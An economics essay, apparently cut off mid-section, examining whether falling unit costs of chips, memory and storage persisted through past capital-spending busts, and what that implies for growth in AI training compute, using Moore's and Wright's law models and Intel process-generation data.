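# Do Technology Cost Trends Survive Financial Busts? Chips, Storage, Bandwidth and AI Training Compute

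## Unit costs, capital spending and the busts in question

Computer hardware has been getting cheaper for about as long as the computer industry has existed. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) charts a roughly exponential fall in the price of a terabyte of storage since the 1950s. The number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches that make it up, has doubled about every two years for more than half a century. Capital spending on hardware has been much less steady. Chip makers, telecom companies and data-centre owners build in booms, and construction has collapsed at the end of several of them.

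Whether costs keep falling through such a collapse matters to economic historians. It also matters for forecasting artificial intelligence, because much of the growth in the largest AI models has come from a spending boom that could itself collapse.

### Cost, price and what a dollar buys

*32GB of DDR5 6000 RAM now costs $450* (Warwick, 2026) put the price of an ordinary 32-gigabyte kit of PC memory at $449.97 in October 2026. The *unit price* is what the buyer pays for one unit of capability, here about $14 per gigabyte. *Price-performance* is the inverse, the capability that a dollar buys, in this case about 71 megabytes. According to TechRadar's *The RAM crisis is getting worse*, this type of memory costs 5.5 times what it did before the current shortage. If the kit's price rose in line with the market, it used to cost around $80, and a dollar bought about 390 megabytes.

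*Unit cost*, unlike price, is what the producer spends to make one unit. The shortage comes from AI data centres bidding for memory, and there is no reason to think that making a gigabyte has become five times as expensive. Slides hosted by JEITA, the trade association of Japan's electronics industry, give price as production cost times a markup. The markup rises in a shortage. In a glut it can drop below one, and producers then sell at a loss. Price changes are therefore weak evidence of whether costs are falling.

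In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2021) expresses the cost of a transistor as the cost of processing a given area of silicon multiplied by the area one transistor takes up. Each new process generation, meaning one step in manufacturing technology, roughly halved that area, while the cost of processing a square centimetre stayed nearly constant over long periods. Halving the area every three years lowers the cost per transistor by 21% a year. When new generations began to arrive every two years, in the mid-1990s, the rate of decline rose to almost 30%. Flamm also finds that the decline has since slowed considerably. Each new generation requires spending on new equipment.

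That is one kind of *capital spending*, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) defines as money spent to acquire, add to or improve property, plant and equipment. Chip factories, fibre networks and data centres all count. When a cloud company fills a building with AI chips, the purchase is capital spending for the cloud company and sales revenue for the chip designer. The factory that made the chips belongs to a third company with its own budget. A collapse can begin at either end of this chain and does not necessarily spread through all of it.

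Price-performance is harder to measure for AI chips than for memory kits. The research group Epoch AI adds up the computing performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides by the dollars spent on them. It counts Nvidia's chips at their sale price, which includes Nvidia's profit margin, and Google's at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, which is much closer to a unit cost. On this measure, Google's TPU v6e delivered about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI warns that the difference in accounting favors Google. Some of the gap is Nvidia's margin, which can shrink without any improvement in manufacturing.

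### How purchases can shrink while hardware gets cheaper

Everything that follows depends on an identity:

*capability bought = dollars spent × capability per dollar*

Because the two terms are multiplied together, their growth factors multiply too. If spending doubles in a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much, the quantity purchased grows 2.8-fold.

The current memory market shows how far the two factors can diverge. Revenue from DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers*. Buyers spent 4.7 times as much for 1.04 times as much memory, so a dollar bought less than a quarter of what it had a year before. Spending alone would therefore greatly overstate the growth in shipments.

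A bust can produce the opposite combination. Suppose that price-performance improves 1.4-fold every year without interruption, and that spending doubles to a peak, drops by 40%, and then stays where it is:

| Year | Dollars spent | Units per dollar | Units bought | Growth factor of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 50 | 0.71 | 36 | |
| Peak | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 2.8 |
| Bust | 60 | 1.40 | 84 | 0.84 |
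| Stagnation | 60 | 1.96 | 118 | 1.4 |

In the bust year, each dollar buys 40% more units than before, but the buyer ends up with 16% fewer units. The trend an engineer plots in units per dollar is unbroken, even though the supplier's unit sales slump. Many loose claims about technologies "surviving" a crash come from looking at only one of these columns.

Purchases shrink when spending falls by a larger percentage than the unit price. A 1.4-fold improvement in price-performance is equivalent to a 29% fall in unit price, so a 20% cut in spending would still have left purchases growing by 12%, whereas the 40% cut shrank them.

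Units bought in a year also differ from units in existence. The 84 units bought in the bust year add to those bought earlier, so the total still rises unless owners scrap more units than they buy. For AI chips, this total is called the *compute stock*. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, better software makes every chip more useful, including old ones, while better hardware improves only chips not yet bought. A company that stops buying therefore gains nothing from next year's cheaper chips.

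### The episodes

From here on, a *bust* means a fall in capital spending of at least a fifth within two years, after a boom. The definition excludes share prices. For the chip industry, IC Insights' *Five of the past six semiconductor industry capex downturns* (2019) lists the periods since 1983 in which capital spending fell by a double-digit percentage: 1985–86, 1992, 1997–98, 2001–02, 2008–09 and 2012–13. A double-digit fall can be smaller than a fifth, so some of these periods may not qualify as busts.

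The dot-com and telecom crash of 2000–02 is best described as a stock-market collapse that included a glut in one industry, telecoms. Shares in internet companies collapsed, but those companies had never built very much, as the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko points out in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*. The heavy physical investment was in telecoms, where firms had laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. The US had a short recession from March to November 2001, according to NBER, the private research bureau that dates US recessions.

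The crisis of 2008–09 was a general financial crisis, in which credit became scarce for borrowers of every kind. The US recession lasted from December 2007 to June 2009.

Memory chips have their own downturns, which are mainly collapses in price. One maker's chips are much like another's, so makers compete on price, and they tend to keep producing as the market falls in the hope that a rival gives up first. Whether a downturn was also a bust depends on whether the makers cut their budgets.

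The slump of 1997–98 coincided with the Asian financial crisis and lasted two years, while earlier slumps had lasted one. The slump of 2007–08 is harder to classify. In Chip History's *The DRAM crash of 2008*, the industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson insists that it came from the wider economy and not from excess supply. Asia Business Daily's *Why Does the 'Bandochae Boritgogae' Occur?* describes the same period as a contest in overproduction that ended with the bankruptcy of the German producer Qimonda. Hutcheson's own chronology has prices falling sharply early in 2007, well before the recession began, which suggests that the slump was already under way when the crisis made it much worse.

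The two most recent downturns look like gluts in one industry, since the NBER records no US recession in either period. In 2018–19 the chip market weakened, and the American memory maker Micron announced it would cut capital spending in its next financial year. In 2022–23 memory makers blamed weak consumer demand, and Semiconductor Digest also cites supply-chain trouble and bloated inventories. By January 2023 the equipment maker Lam Research was reporting an unprecedented drop in orders as its memory customers cut back, according to Fortune (2023).

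A financial crisis is a harder test of a cost trend than a glut because of its effect on borrowing. In an ordinary glut, a healthy memory maker can borrow to keep buying new equipment. In a financial crisis, Hutcheson argues, the loans disappear just when prices are lowest.

### The argument

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one AI model. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) forecasts that when the money stops growing, training compute will grow only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states more cautiously that if AI investments fail to earn revenue, companies may cut them sharply, and the growth of training compute would then "slow substantially".

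Forecasts of this kind need an assumption about hardware. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make theirs explicit. They convert OpenAI's projected spending into operations on the assumption that operations per dollar go on improving at the rate of 2018–2025, even as the growth of spending slows. That may well be right. But the identity gives no support for it, because an identity holds whatever the two factors do, and they could easily fall together. The record of past busts is the obvious place to look for a reason to believe that they would not. Set out in full, the argument runs:

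1. In past busts, capital spending fell steeply.
2. Unit costs nevertheless kept falling, at close to their earlier rate.
3. Whatever kept them falling would also work for AI chips.
4. Most of the growth in training compute comes from growing spending.

A bust would slow the growth of training compute towards the pace at which hardware improves, and below that pace while spending is falling.

If the famous crashes had been little more than falls in share prices, Premise 1 would be false, and we could learn nothing about AI from the cost trend's survival. Odlyzko's remark about the dot-com companies shows that this is a real concern for at least part of the record. The writer Benjamin Todd suggests that AI stocks could likewise crash without investment falling much, because the largest cloud companies have steady revenues from other business. Todd adds that this seemed more plausible when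 less of the construction was financed by debt.

A bust after which unit costs stalled, or fell noticeably more slowly for years, would refute premise 2. Prices can hide such a change, because a memory maker dumping its inventory cuts the price of a bit whether or not the next bit has become cheaper to make. According to Hutcheson, a maker that cannot afford to replace its tools drops off the leading edge, and its costs stop falling. If enough makers were in that position at once, costs across the industry would fall more slowly.

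Critics focus on premise 3, which fails if costs kept falling in earlier busts for reasons that are now missing. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* suggests one such reason. Hardware may need ever larger research budgets to keep improving at the same pace, and chip companies pay for research out of sales. If spending on chips levels off, research levels off too, and the gains could drop to almost nothing. The same commenter concedes that phones and other products might bring in enough money to keep the research going. Nesov replies that the price-performance trend has outlasted many specific explanations of what was driving it. That is a fair point about the past, but it leaves open whether the trend ever had to continue without a growing market.

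If premise 3 failed, chips would also stop getting cheaper. Flat spending would then buy the same number of chips each year, and the conclusion would understate the AI slowdown.

A failure of premise 4 would have the opposite effect. If most of the growth in training compute came from better chips, or from running the same machines for longer, a bust would remove only a minor source of that growth. At first sight, the evidence favours the premise. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the growth of AI supercomputers mainly to a surge in investment, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute is growing fivefold a year, training costs 3.5-fold and chip performance per dollar only 1.49-fold.

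Even if all four premises are true, the slowdown may not come right away. Todd observes that past investment has already "baked in" a lot of compute growth, so a cut in capital spending might take a couple of years to slow that growth.

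## What counts as a cost trend surviving a bust

Premise 2 is that unit costs kept falling through past busts at close to their earlier rate. Testing it requires knowing what would count as a failure. A cost might stop falling for a year and then fall as fast as before, or it might fall half as fast from then on, and the two cases can look the same when the bust ends.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a product's unit cost has been falling 30% a year when a two-year bust begins. In the table, the unit cost is 100 at the start of the bust, and the seller's price equals the unit cost in normal times.

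| Outcome | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 49 | 17 | 2.8 |
| Level shift (one year's progress lost) | 70 | 24 | 4.0 |
| Lasting change of slope (15% a year from now on) | 72 | 44 | 20 |
| Temporary price swing | cost 49, price 30 | both 17 | both 2.8 |

After the level shift, the cost falls at its old slope but stays a year behind schedule, which here means 43% above the old line at every later date. The change of slope raises the cost far more in the long run: after ten years, the product costs seven times what it would have. But after two years the cost is 70 with the level shift and 72 with the change of slope, too close to tell which of the two happened.

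A buyer who followed only prices would also misjudge how steadily costs were falling. They would see prices fall 45% a year during the glut and then 18% a year for the next three years, while the producer's unit cost fell 30% a year throughout.

Only a lasting change in slope would refute premise 2. A level shift is compatible with it, but still matters. If a two-year bust eliminates one year's worth of progress, improvement runs at half its usual pace during those two years.

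Lasting changes of slope do happen. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) found in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* that the cost of building a coal-fired power station in the United States fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990 and then levelled off. They attribute at least part of the reversal to pollution controls, so a slope can change for reasons unrelated to an investment bust. Computing has had a milder change, with Coyle and Hampton (2023) reporting in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* that the cost of computation has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s, but that there was no earlier slowdown. This gives some support to premise 2, because a lasting slowdown that began in 2001 or 2008 should have shown up sooner.

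### A century on one chart

A famous chart has been used to support a much stronger claim than premise 2. The futurist Ray Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money could buy, starting with machines from around 1900, and the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson has kept the chart up to date. In *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), Jurvetson writes that the Great Depression, the world wars and various recessions made no meaningful difference to the long-term trajectory. Four months after a severe US recession ended, he had already written in *Ray Kurzweil's Optimistic Prognosis for Technology* (2009) that he saw "absolutely no coupling to the economy".

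The economist William Nordhaus gives reasons to doubt this. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gathered prices and performance for 253 devices, from mechanical adding machines to personal computers, and estimated how fast the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell in each period. Converted from logarithmic rates to ordinary percentages, the estimates are:

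| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing |
|---|---|
| Up to 1945 | 0.6% |
| 1945–55 | 36% |
| 1955–65 | 35% |
| 1965–75 | 30% |
| 1975–85 | 19% |
| 1985–95 | 52% |
| From 1995 | 46% |

The figure for the years before 1945 has a standard error of one percentage point, so it is compatible with no progress. If so, there was hardly any trend for the Depression to interrupt. Moravec (1998) gives a higher estimate in *ROBOT*, where the speed of calculation rises a thousandfold over manual methods between 1900 and 1940, or about 19% a year. Nordhaus estimates that the best pre-war machines were only ten to a hundred times as fast as a person with pencil and paper, and warns of large errors in the early data.

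Moravec writes that the pace quickened when electronic computers appeared during the Second World War, and Nordhaus finds a major break in the trend at around the same time. So it is odd to cite the war as evidence that great events leave the trend alone. Nordhaus's most likely date for the break is 1944, but the data cannot distinguish that year from the years around it with much confidence. Data that cannot precisely date a jump from 0.6% to 36% a year are unlikely to show a two-year pause in the 1930s.

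In the decade after 1975, costs fell at little more than half their earlier pace, and Nordhaus could not settle when the slowdown began or what caused it. The slowdown is easy to miss on a chart of the whole century. The vertical axis of *Moore's Law over 125 Years* spans a factor of about ten billion billion, and each division stands for a hundredfold gain. On a print 20 centimetres high, a two-year halt in a trend that doubles every two years would move all the later points by about 3 millimetres.

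Each dot on the chart is the best machine of its day, not a typical one, and Jurvetson mentions thousands of "invisible dots" below the frontier. A record of this kind can never get worse. If nobody builds a better machine for two years, the chart has no dot for those years, and the reader looks ahead to the next one. Two-year gaps are common anyway, since Kurzweil did not start from a yearly survey of prices. The source list, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, consists of computer chronologies, magazine articles and histories of particular machines. The dates can also be unreliable. One of Jurvetson's readers asked why the chart puts Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design of 1837, at around 1898, and wondered whether the dot might stand for another inventor's machine of 1909.

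People can overlook slowdowns much longer than two years. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on a web forum, adds one new graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and concludes that the trend has continued "essentially unabated" since 1900. A former chip designer replied that price-performance had taken six years to improve a hundredfold up to 2003, nine years to improve another hundredfold, and eleven years for the hundredfold after that. Those intervals correspond to yearly gains of 2.2-fold, 1.7-fold and 1.5-fold. The poster had updated the chart by hand for years and still saw a steady trend, despite this large change in slope.

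Jurvetson's claim is safest when read narrowly, to mean that over several decades computing has always gone back to improving quickly after recessions. This reading allows for level shifts and leaves open what the "old slope" is. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) argue in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so its slope has been getting steeper. The natural comparison for a bust is therefore the decade or two before it, not the whole century.

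People have also changed slopes on purpose. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* quotes Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, as saying "We changed the slope" about the chip industry's switch to two-year process generations. If managers can raise the pace to beat their competitors, they can presumably also lower it when money runs out.

### How large a setback would show up

A fairer test compares the cost after a bust with a forecast made just before it. This requires some idea of how wrong such forecasts are in ordinary times. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, supply one by treating Moore's law as a random walk with drift:

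*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (negative if the cost is falling), and *n* is a random shock with a standard deviation of *K*. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so a bad year raises all later costs and acts as a small level shift.

The more traditional method fits a straight line to the logarithms of cost and treats each year's departure from the line as temporary, like a price swing, so the forecast for the following year is back on the line. A modest permanent setback, which is ordinary in the random walk model, would look like a broken trend to someone who had fitted a line.

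To forecast, Farmer and Lafond take the average yearly change so far and extend it. If the record contains *m* yearly changes and the forecast looks τ years ahead, the variance of the error is

*K*² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The first term in the brackets comes from future shocks and grows with the horizon. The second comes from errors in estimating the slope and is larger when the record is short.

Farmer and Lafond started with cost records for 66 technologies, ranging from beer to DNA sequencing, and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. For every possible past year, they used six years of data to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model allows. They attribute this to *autocorrelation*,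 the tendency of one bad year to follow another.

This is good evidence that cost trends are persistent enough to forecast, but weaker evidence about busts. The study pooled good and bad years and measured the size of forecast errors overall. The 13 technologies dropped from the study, among them nuclear power, include those whose costs had not fallen. A product whose trend a bust had ended early might well have been among them. Farmer and Lafond mention several clear breaks in trend in the remaining data, but consider them too small and too rare to ruin the forecasts.

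To see what the formula implies for a bust, suppose that a cost has been falling 30% a year for 20 years, with yearly noise of 0.15 in logarithms, which is about the figure for solar panels. The bust lasts two years:

variance = 0.15² × (2 + 4/20) = 0.0495, so the standard deviation is 0.22

One year's progress at this slope lowers the logarithm of the cost by 0.36. If the bust erases a full year of progress, the cost ends up 1.6 standard deviations above the forecast, less than the 2.1 or so that the conventional 5% test requires with 20 years of data. In the earlier table, the forecast for the end of the bust is 49, with a 95% range from about 31 to 78, so the level shift to 70 falls inside the range. Shortfalls at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

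Cost trends in computer hardware are noisier than this. The next table uses the slopes and noise that Farmer and Lafond estimate for three kinds of hardware, and again assumes 20 years of data and a two-year bust.

| | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly noise (logarithms) | One lost year, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case | 30% | 0.15 | 1.6 |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 0.32 | 1.2 |
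| DRAM | 36% | 0.38 | 0.8 |

For DRAM, progress could stop for both years and the cost would still be only 1.6 standard deviations off the forecast. Autocorrelation also makes a break in the trend harder to detect. With the autocorrelation value that best fits Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors, the standard deviation in the worked case rises from 0.22 to 0.27, so the lost year equals only 1.3 standard deviations.

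Waiting for more data does not make a level shift easier to detect. Ten years after the start of the bust, the forecast error has a standard deviation of 0.58, and the lost year amounts to only 0.6 standard deviations. A lasting change of slope does become easier to detect, because the shortfall keeps growing. If the yearly fall drops from 30% to 15%, the cost is 1.7 standard deviations above the forecast after two years, 2.6 after five and 3.3 after ten. The historical record is therefore good evidence on whether busts permanently halved the slope, but very weak evidence on whether they set the industry back a year. A finding of "no significant effect" for a two-year bust rules out less than it seems to.

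Combining several technologies would make the test more sensitive if their random shocks were independent. If four such products, each like the one in the worked case, all lost a year, the combined loss would stand out at 3.2 standard deviations. But chips, disks and network equipment share suppliers, customers and some of their science, so four records of computer hardware contain less information than four unrelated ones.

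### Moore's law and Wright's law in a bust

The forecasts so far use Moore's law as a rule that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced. The main alternative, Wright's law, comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total the industry has ever made, doubles. If Wright's law holds, a bust that reduces output should slow the fall in cost.

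Suppose output had grown 40% a year for a long time while unit cost fell 30% a year, and that output now drops by 30%. Moore's law predicts another 30% fall in cost. Wright's law takes a few more steps:

1. Call last year's output 100. After long growth at 40% a year, cumulative production is 350 (100 last year, 71 the year before, 51 before that, and so on).
2. Cumulative production had also been growing 40% a year, and each such increase multiplied the cost by 0.7. The exponent that connects the two is ln 0.7 / ln 1.4 = −1.06, which amounts to a 52% fall in cost for every doubling.
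3. This year's output is 70, so cumulative production rises to 420, an increase of only 20%.
4. The cost is multiplied by 1.2 to the power −1.06, or 0.82. It falls by about 18%.

If output stays at 70 for a second year, the cost falls another 15%. Cumulative production is then 490, which is 40% more than before the bust, so under Wright's law the two years of bust have brought one ordinary year of progress. The statistical example also lost one year of progress, which amounted to 1.6 standard deviations. So even in a series with fairly little noise, we could not reliably distinguish the two laws using a bust of this size.

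What happens to output after the bust matters more. Under Wright's law, if output stayed at 70 indefinitely, each year would add a smaller percentage to cumulative production, and by the tenth year the cost would be falling only about 7% a year, a lasting change of slope. If output instead went back to growing 40% a year after the first bad year, the old slope would gradually return, with the cost about two years behind its former schedule, which is a level shift. Under Moore's law, neither the bust nor its aftermath affects the cost trend.

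The answer also depends on whether output is counted in wafers, the thin discs of silicon that chip makers cut into chips, or in bits. Suppose the output figures above refer to wafers and each wafer holds 40% more bits every year. Output in bits had then been growing 96% a year, and the bust reduces it by just 2%. The choice hardly affects the predicted fall in cost in the first year, which is 19% counting bits and 18% counting wafers, because the exponent must also change to fit the same history. But if wafer output then stays flat, the number of bits produced still grows 40% a year through density alone. By the tenth year, Wright's law predicts a 16% fall in cost counting bits and 7% counting wafers.

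Neither wafers nor bits are obviously the right unit. Wafers are a reasonable measure of manufacturing experience. Bits are what customers buy, but packing more of them onto a wafer is one of the main ways to make each bit cheaper, so a forecaster who counts bits is partly using the improvement to predict itself. Forecasters have to choose a unit before they can say what Wright's law implied for a year such as 2001, when silicon shipments fell.

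Wright's law and Moore's law are very hard to separate using data from normal times. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared their forecasts for 51 technologies, nearly the same set that Farmer and Lafond had used. The Wright's law forecasts used the industry's actual future production, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Despite this considerable advantage, they were only slightly better, and the errors of the two laws were highly correlated. Wright's law left a little less of the yearly change in cost unexplained than Moore's law did for transistors (0.226 against 0.240 in logarithms), but more for hard disks (0.364 against 0.314).

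This is because these industries had mostly grown at a steady pace. If cumulative production rises by the same percentage every year, a constant fall per doubling is also a constant fall per year, so the laws give identical forecasts. Fluctuations in yearly output have little effect on this match, because one year's output is a small part of everything ever made. Under a formula that Lafond and colleagues derive, cumulative production growth fluctuates only about 0.4 times as much as output growth in an industry growing 40% a year. In the hard-disk data, the standard deviation was 0.31 for yearly output growth and 0.13 for cumulative production growth.

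Only a large and lasting fall in output would clearly separate the predictions of Moore's law and Wright's law. The sample had few such falls because it was selected for technologies whose production grew. The near-tie shows that time is a good proxy for experience as long as the two increase together, so it is a poor reason to trust Moore's law in a bust.

Their definition of experience also leaves out the current year's production, on the assumption that lessons from the factory take time to affect costs. Both laws therefore predict a 30% fall in the year that output drops, and the 18% figure applies a year later. A study of the bust year alone would find the cost trend intact whichever law was true.

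Even a clear slowdown would not show what caused it. Lafond and colleagues stress that the correlation between cost and cumulative production is well established, but the causal link is not. Production may lower costs through practice, but lower costs also raise sales and therefore production, which would create much the same correlation. Separating the two effects requires cases where something other than cost changed output, such as wartime orders.

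## Logic chips in the spending collapses of 2001–02 and 2008–09

Logic chips process data, whereas memory chips store it. Logic chips include AI chips and the processors in personal computers, whose prices economists have followed closely. Since 2000, chip makers have twice cut their equipment purchases by more than half within two years, so premise 2 can be tested twice.

### Spending, sales and silicon

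SEMI, the trade association for chip makers' suppliers, reports worldwide sales of chip-making equipment. These sales exclude land and buildings but follow capital spending closely enough to stand in for it. In 2009 equipment sales fell 46%, close to the 48% fall in capital spending that Gartner forecast for that year, as reported in Microelectronics International's *Worldwide semiconductor industry capital spending will decline by 47.9 percent* (2010).

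In the dot-com crash, semiconductor equipment sales fell 41% in 2001, to $28.1 billion (Semiconductor Digest, 2002), and another 30% in 2002, to $19.7 billion (Semiconductor Digest, 2004). In the financial crisis, they fell 31% in 2008 (DIGITIMES, *Semiconductor equipment sales fall 31% in 2008, says SEMI*) and 46% in 2009 (Evertiq, *Sales of semiconductor manufacturing equipment declined 46% in 2009*, 2010). Sales then rose 148% in 2010 (SEMI, 2011).

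The table compares this record with the progress of the technology. Process generations are named after a feature size in nanometres (nm). The last column shows how fast processor prices were falling on Flamm's quality-adjusted index. Percentages in brackets are changes from the year before. The sales and silicon columns have blanks only outside the bust years of 2001–02 and 2008–09.

| Year | Equipment sales ($bn) | Chip sales ($bn) | Silicon shipped (million sq. in.) | New generation at Intel | Yearly fall in processor prices |
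|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 47.7 | 204 (+37%) | 5,600 | | 66% |
| 2001 | 28.1 (−41%) | 139 (−32%) | 3,940 (−29%) | 130 nm | 66% |
| 2002 | 19.7 (−30%) | 141 (+1%) | 4,681 (+19%) | | 50% |
| 2003 | 22.2 (+12%) | 166 (+18%) | | | 50% |
| 2004 | | 213 (+28%) | 6,262 | 90 nm | 50%, then 10% from April |
| 2005 | | | 6,645 (+6%) | | 10% |
| 2006 | about 40 | | 7,996 (+20%) | 65 nm | 40% |
| 2007 | about 43 (+6%) | 256 | 8,661 (+8%) | 45 nm | 40% |
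| 2008 | 29.5 (−31%) | 249 (−3%) | 8,137 (−6%) | | 40% |
| 2009 | 15.9 (−46%) | 226 (−9%) | 6,707 (−18%) | | 14% |
| 2010 | 39.5 (+148%) | | 9,370 (+40%) | 32 nm | 14% |

From peak to trough, equipment sales fell 59% in the 2001–02 bust and 63% in the 2008–09 bust. Demand for chips was far weaker in the first. Chip sales fell from a record $204 billion in 2000 (*Semiconductor Market Tops $200 Billion for First Time*) to $139 billion in 2001 (Vision Systems Design, *SIA reports $139 billion in sales for 2001 global chip market*, 2002), then grew only 1.3% in 2002 (Vision Systems Design, *Global chip sales up 1.3% in recovery year*). In the financial crisis, they fell 2.8% in 2008 (Semiconductor Industry Association, *Global Semiconductor Sales Fell by 2.8 Percent in 2008*, 2009) and 9% in 2009 (Semiconductor Industry Association, *Global Chip Sales Decline In 2009*, 2010).

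Chip makers cut equipment spending by a much larger percentage than their sales fell. For every dollar of chips sold, the industry bought 23 cents of equipment in 2000 and 14 cents in 2002. The amount fell again from 17 cents in 2007 to 7 cents in 2009.

Silicon shipments, which measure how much the factories were processing, fell 29% in 2001, according to Electronics Online's *Silicon industry revenues fell to $10.4 billion in 2001* (2002). They rose 19% in 2002, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Wafer shipments up sharply, revenue rebound weaker*, and passed their old peak in 2004. They kept growing after that, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Silicon Wafer Shipments Continue Growth Trend in '05* (2006) and Silicon Semiconductor's *Silicon wafer shipments see growth for fifth consecutive year*. In the later slump, shipments in the first quarter of 2009 were 57% below those of a year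 earlier, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Silicon wafer shipments decline*, though the yearly totals in SEMI's *Revenues Improve but Remain Well Below 2007 Peak* (2018) show a milder fall.

Equipment spending took much longer to recover from the dot-com crash than from the financial crisis. In 2007, near the top of the next boom, it was still below its 2000 level, whereas it recovered most of its financial-crisis losses in 2010 alone. The dot-com bust is therefore the better test of whether cost trends survive a long period of reduced spending.

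Such swings are hard to forecast. In December 2008, SEMI expected equipment sales to fall 21% in 2009 (Circuits Assembly, 2008), but they fell more than twice as much. A year later, it expected 53% growth in 2010 (Circuits Assembly, 2009), about a third of the actual growth.

### New process generations and the cost of a transistor

In 2012 and 2015, Intel, the largest maker of computer processors, showed its investors indexes of its manufacturing cost per transistor. Flamm reads the figures off the published graphs and combines them with the quarter in which Intel launched its first product in each generation. The two indexes differ greatly.

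| Generation | First Intel product | Years since the last one | Fall in cost per transistor, 2012 version | The same per year | Fall in cost per transistor, 2015 version | The same per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 1995 Q2 | | | | | |
| 250 nm | 1997 Q3 | 2.25 | 34% | 17% | | |
| 180 nm | 1999 Q2 | 1.75 | 40% | 23% | | |
| 130 nm | 2001 Q1 | 1.75 | 50% | 32% | | |
| 90 nm | 2004 Q1 | 3.0 | 68% | 32% | 32% | 12% |
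| 65 nm | 2006 Q1 | 2.0 | 51% | 30% | 29% | 16% |
| 45 nm | 2007 Q4 | 1.75 | 44% | 28% | 29% | 18% |
| 32 nm | 2010 Q1 | 2.25 | 36% | 18% | 29% | 14% |
| 22 nm | 2012 Q2 | 2.25 | 37% | 18% | 27% | 13% |
| 14 nm | 2014 Q3 | 2.25 | | | 38% | 19% |

In the 2012 version, the dot-com bust had no visible effect on transistor costs, which fell 32% a year just before it, 32% a year during it and 30% a year afterwards.

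The dates, however, show a delay around the 2001–02 bust. The 90 nm generation took three years to arrive, when the usual gap was about two. That gap might be an accident of dating, because Flamm dates the start of 130 nm to 2001 in one table and 2002 in another. But Intel's total time from 180 nm to 90 nm doesn't depend on that date. Those two generations took 4.75 years, compared with 4 years for the two before them and 3.75 for the two after.

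Transistor costs kept falling at their old rate because the industry was also moving from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers, which make each square centimetre of silicon cheaper to process. The neighbouring generations each cut the cost of a transistor by about half. With the new wafers, the 90 nm generation cut it by 68%, leaving it about a third lower than an ordinary generation would have. At a 30% annual decline, that extra reduction equals about fifteen months of progress, more than enough to offset the delay.

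So the cost trend continued, but costs would probably have been lower still without the delay. The 2015 version supports this. It seems to start with the larger wafers already in use, which excludes their benefit, and it shows costs falling only 12% a year across the bust, the slowest rate in the series. If 90 nm had arrived after two years, the same improvement would have been about 18% a year, in line with the declines that followed.

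A shortage of money may have caused the delay, but so may engineering trouble, since chips of this generation had serious heat problems. Under Wright's law, the fall in production alone would cause some delay. If silicon shipments had been growing 10% a year before each bust, the shortfall of 2001–02 would have delayed progress by about 0.6 years, and that of 2008–09 by about half a year. Moore's law predicts no delay in either case. Intel was about nine months late in the first bust and at most three months late in the second, when its 32 nm process arrived 2.25 years after its predecessor. Two observations like these are not enough to show which law is more accurate.

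The comparison also depends on getting the pace before the dot-com bust right. Earlier industry road maps dated the switch to two-year generations to 1995, but later ones moved it to 1998. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2008) argued for a date closer to the mid-1990s, and Flamm finds them persuasive. If they are right, the fast pace was already well established when spending collapsed, and it should have been easy to notice if the bust had ended it. Intel's own acceleration was partly catching up, since it was three years behind the makers of memory chips in 1991 and had drawn level by 1997.

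Neither of Intel's cost indexes is very reliable on its own, and the launch dates are firmer evidence. The 2015 index revised the figures for years a decade earlier, changing annual declines of around 30% to 12–18%. Flamm suspects that Intel had stopped counting the transistors on actual chips and started using a theoretical density, which ignores the extra space that complex wiring needs. The revised figures also show transistor area shrinking by exactly 38% in five consecutive generations, which looks more like a trend line than measurements.

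Launch dates describe only the best technology on sale. If a company launched a new generation on time but left most of its factories on the old one, the average transistor would get cheaper more slowly than the dates suggest. In 2009, at least, makers of logic chips seem to have given priority to upgrades. Their spending fell 26%, much less than the industry's total, while they concentrated on moving to the next generation, according to siliconindia's *Semiconductor manufacturing equipment spending drops 46 Percent in 2009*.

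### What quality adjustment does

A processor's price alone is a poor measure of progress, because each year's processor is a different product. If Intel sells a chip for $300 and a year later sells one that is 50% faster for the same price, the price of a given amount of speed has fallen by a third. A *quality-adjusted* index is meant to measure that fall.

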